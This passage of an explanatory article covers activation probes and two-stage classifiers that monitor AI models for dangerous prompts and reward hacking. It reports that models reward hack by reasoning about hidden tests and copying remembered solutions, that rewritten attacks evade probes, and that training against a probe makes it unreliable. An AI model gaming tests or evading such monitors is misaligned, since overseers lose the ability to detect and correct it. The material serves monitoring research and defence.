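| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

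At this threshold, the averaging probe was almost useless on long prompts, flagging 0.9% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless prompts. The moving-average probe, which has the same kind of weights and reads one direction per token, caught 98% of the long attacks. One direction was therefore enough to detect these attacks, and averaging had obscured the signal. But the moving average also raised the false alarm rate, from 0.5% to 13.6% on long harmless prompts and from 8% to 75% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

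On long prompts, how a probe combined tokens also mattered more than how many directions it could read. The attention and MultiMax probes both read many directions through an MLP, but the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the MultiMax probe missed 0.4%. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set using only short prompts. A separate threshold for long prompts might have improved several of the probes.

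They chose attention in windows for further experiments because it reliably had a lower overall error score than the older designs when they resampled their training runs. A variant scored slightly better but had much larger error bars. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well but required 22 times as much compute for training. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, produced a probe of similar quality after trying about 2,500 designs. Its best designs included a step much like MultiMax.

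Some of the test sets were small. Every false positive rate that Kramár and colleagues report for the multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them. One more false alarm would then raise the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The overall error score weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it can be low even when a probe misses many attacks. The averaging probe's error is only 6.2%, although it misses nearly all long attacks.

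The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted language models, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe to clear prompts with very low scores and flag those with very high scores, and a language model to judge the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error score, although the error bars overlapped.

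Attackers could evade both the probes and the language models. The windowed probe missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as narratives, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Anthropic's probes, from first tests to production traffic

Anthropic's researchers wanted a cheaper replacement for separate classifiers that screen prompts for dangerous requests. Screening prompts with a smaller Claude model added about 25% to the cost of running the larger one. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of questions and another 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, who try to get past safeguards so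 that developers can fix them.

They compared the probes with classifiers made from smaller language models. The costs below are percentages of the cost of running the guarded model. The figures for the moving average, the average and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the true ones confidential.

| Monitor | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Below a small model that costs 0.6% |
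| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between small models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving average |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a model that costs 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured performance at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, using a logarithmic scale that gives strict thresholds more weight than ordinary AUROC does. Their harmless test set contained many borderline prompts, so a given threshold would probably cause fewer false alarms on normal traffic than on this test set.

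They also used the cheap monitors to decide which prompts a large classifier should read. If a fraction f of harmless prompts passes to the second stage, then

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage.

If the first stage uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the second stage uses as much as the guarded model, and 5% of prompts go on to the second stage, the total is 5.1%. The moving-average probe reduced the compute needed for the large classifier more than tenfold with little loss of performance. But no red-teamer had attacked the probes directly, so the results did not measure how well they would resist someone trying to fool them.

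Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed this with a system that they did test against such attackers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Unlike the 2025 probes, which read only prompts, the new system also monitors the model's response as it appears. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe's score with that of a separate language-model classifier. The two make partly different mistakes, so together they are more robust than either alone.

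The new probes can read activations from several layers at once. During training, the researchers averaged each probe's scores over a sliding window so that one unusual token would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Each label applies to an entire exchange, even if the response is harmless for its first 200 tokens and harmful only at the end. The researchers therefore modified the loss function to concentrate training on the tokens that matter most for the label.

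In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. It needed less than a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes.

In that earlier two-stage system, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage therefore used 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe that used no compute would cut the total by a factor of about 4.3. The rest of the eightfold reduction must have come from other changes, such as sending fewer exchanges to the second stage.

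Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. None found one method that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is the best evidence so far that a system with a linear probe at its first stage can withstand deliberate attacks. Because the attacks tested the whole system, they do not show how often the probe alone would have failed.

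### False alarms when harm is rare

A second stage is valuable mainly because most of the traffic is harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million interactions are harmful, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are right. Its false positive rate would have to be 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right at the same true positive rate.

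Suppose a language model with the same two error rates checks every alarm. If its mistakes are independent of the probe's, it confirms 810 of the true alarms and about 100 of the false ones.

| Monitor | Interactions the language model reads | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Language model alone | 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
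| Both, independent mistakes | 10,890 | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Both, shared mistakes | 10,890 | 810 | 1,998 | 29% |
| Both, with a lower threshold for the probe | 100,880 | 882 | 999 | 47% |

The combination is much more precise than either monitor alone, even though the language model reads only 1% of the traffic. But the number of missed cases rises from 100 to 190, because both monitors now have to flag a harmful interaction.

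The benefit shrinks if the same harmless inputs trigger false alarms in both monitors. The fourth row covers the case where the language model wrongly confirms 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%. This could happen with questions from security students, which resemble attacks in both wording and activations.

Lowering the probe's threshold recovers some of the missed cases. In the last row, the probe catches 98% of harmful interactions and flags 10% of harmless ones, again assuming that the second stage makes its mistakes independently. The system then misses 118 cases, but the language model processes nine times as many interactions.

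Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar gain in their 2025 tests, where two stages sometimes performed slightly better than the best classifier alone. They warn that this may not hold against attackers. If an attacker can get the probe to classify a harmful prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger model.

### Reward hacking, where the behaviour is common

False alarms are a much smaller problem when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, reward hacked in 50–96% of their attempts at tasks from three benchmarks. For example, models reasoned about hidden tests and copied remembered solutions after being told to solve the problem themselves.

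A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would be right in 99% of its alarms if half of the attempts were hacks. If 96% of the attempts were hacks, a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right in 96% of its alarms. The share of correct alarms is therefore a poor measure of a monitor when most attempts are hacks, and a useful test has to measure how often the monitor flags the few honest attempts.

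Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, computed its direction as a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, its researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test, and another was about an image-processing system that secretly stored information it would need later.

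These texts suggest that the direction represents something broader than a coding pattern. But they only describe cheating, so the direction might also respond when a model explains reward hacking to a user or reviews another model's work for signs of it. A test set for this monitor should include honest examples of both tasks.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the monitored model's written reasoning (chain of thought). These cases are the best argument for a probe, but they are the hardest to label. If the written reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, reviewers must judge from the monitored model's actions whether the probe or the language model was right.

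The company proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to find tasks that encourage cheating, such as impossible ones. Correcting these tasks would not directly reward the model for avoiding detection, unlike training against the probe's score. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, such training made fixed probes unreliable.

### What developers cannot see in use

Operators can review the interactions a monitor flags, but the harmful ones it misses are mixed in with harmless traffic. In the base-rate example, the probe alone leaves 989,110 interactions unflagged, 100 of them harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged interactions at random would find about one harmful one on average. Reviewers would have to read hundreds of thousands to estimate the miss rate even roughly.

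A monitor's flag rate alone doesn't show what share of harmful exchanges it catches. Anthropic's 2026 system flags 0.05% of exchanges, so at most about 0.05% of harmless exchanges cause false alarms. But it would miss at least half of the harmful exchanges if one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, and it could catch all of them if only one in 100,000 were.

Developers measure how often probes miss attacks by using attacks they wrote or collected, which may differ from those that occur in use. Many of the test prompts were synthetic, including the long prompts and multi-turn conversations in the Gemini tests and most of the harmful prompts in Anthropic's 2025 study. The results apply only to the tested versions of the models, since an update can move a probe's scores past its threshold.

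Red-teaming provides more realistic attacks, but few of them succeed. In tests of two Anthropic systems that did not use probes, red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in its successor over 226,000. At the older system's rate, we would expect about four in the second test. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in the successor's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

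Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own monitors. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on Gemini or Claude because they have no access to the activations, and they cannot check the savings because Anthropic keeps its costs confidential. Kramár and colleagues did repeat part of their work on open models and public datasets. In those tests, the training and test data came from the same distribution, and ordinary attention probes worked very well.

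The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported from AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

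That finding mainly concerns monitors that read text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as one frontier AI agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning. If models reason less in writing, such a monitor has less to read, but a probe may still find a signal in the activations.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives these changes as a reason for Anthropic to develop and deploy monitors that read activations. The changes also make probes harder to validate, because reviewers often rely on written reasoning to decide whether an alarm was right.
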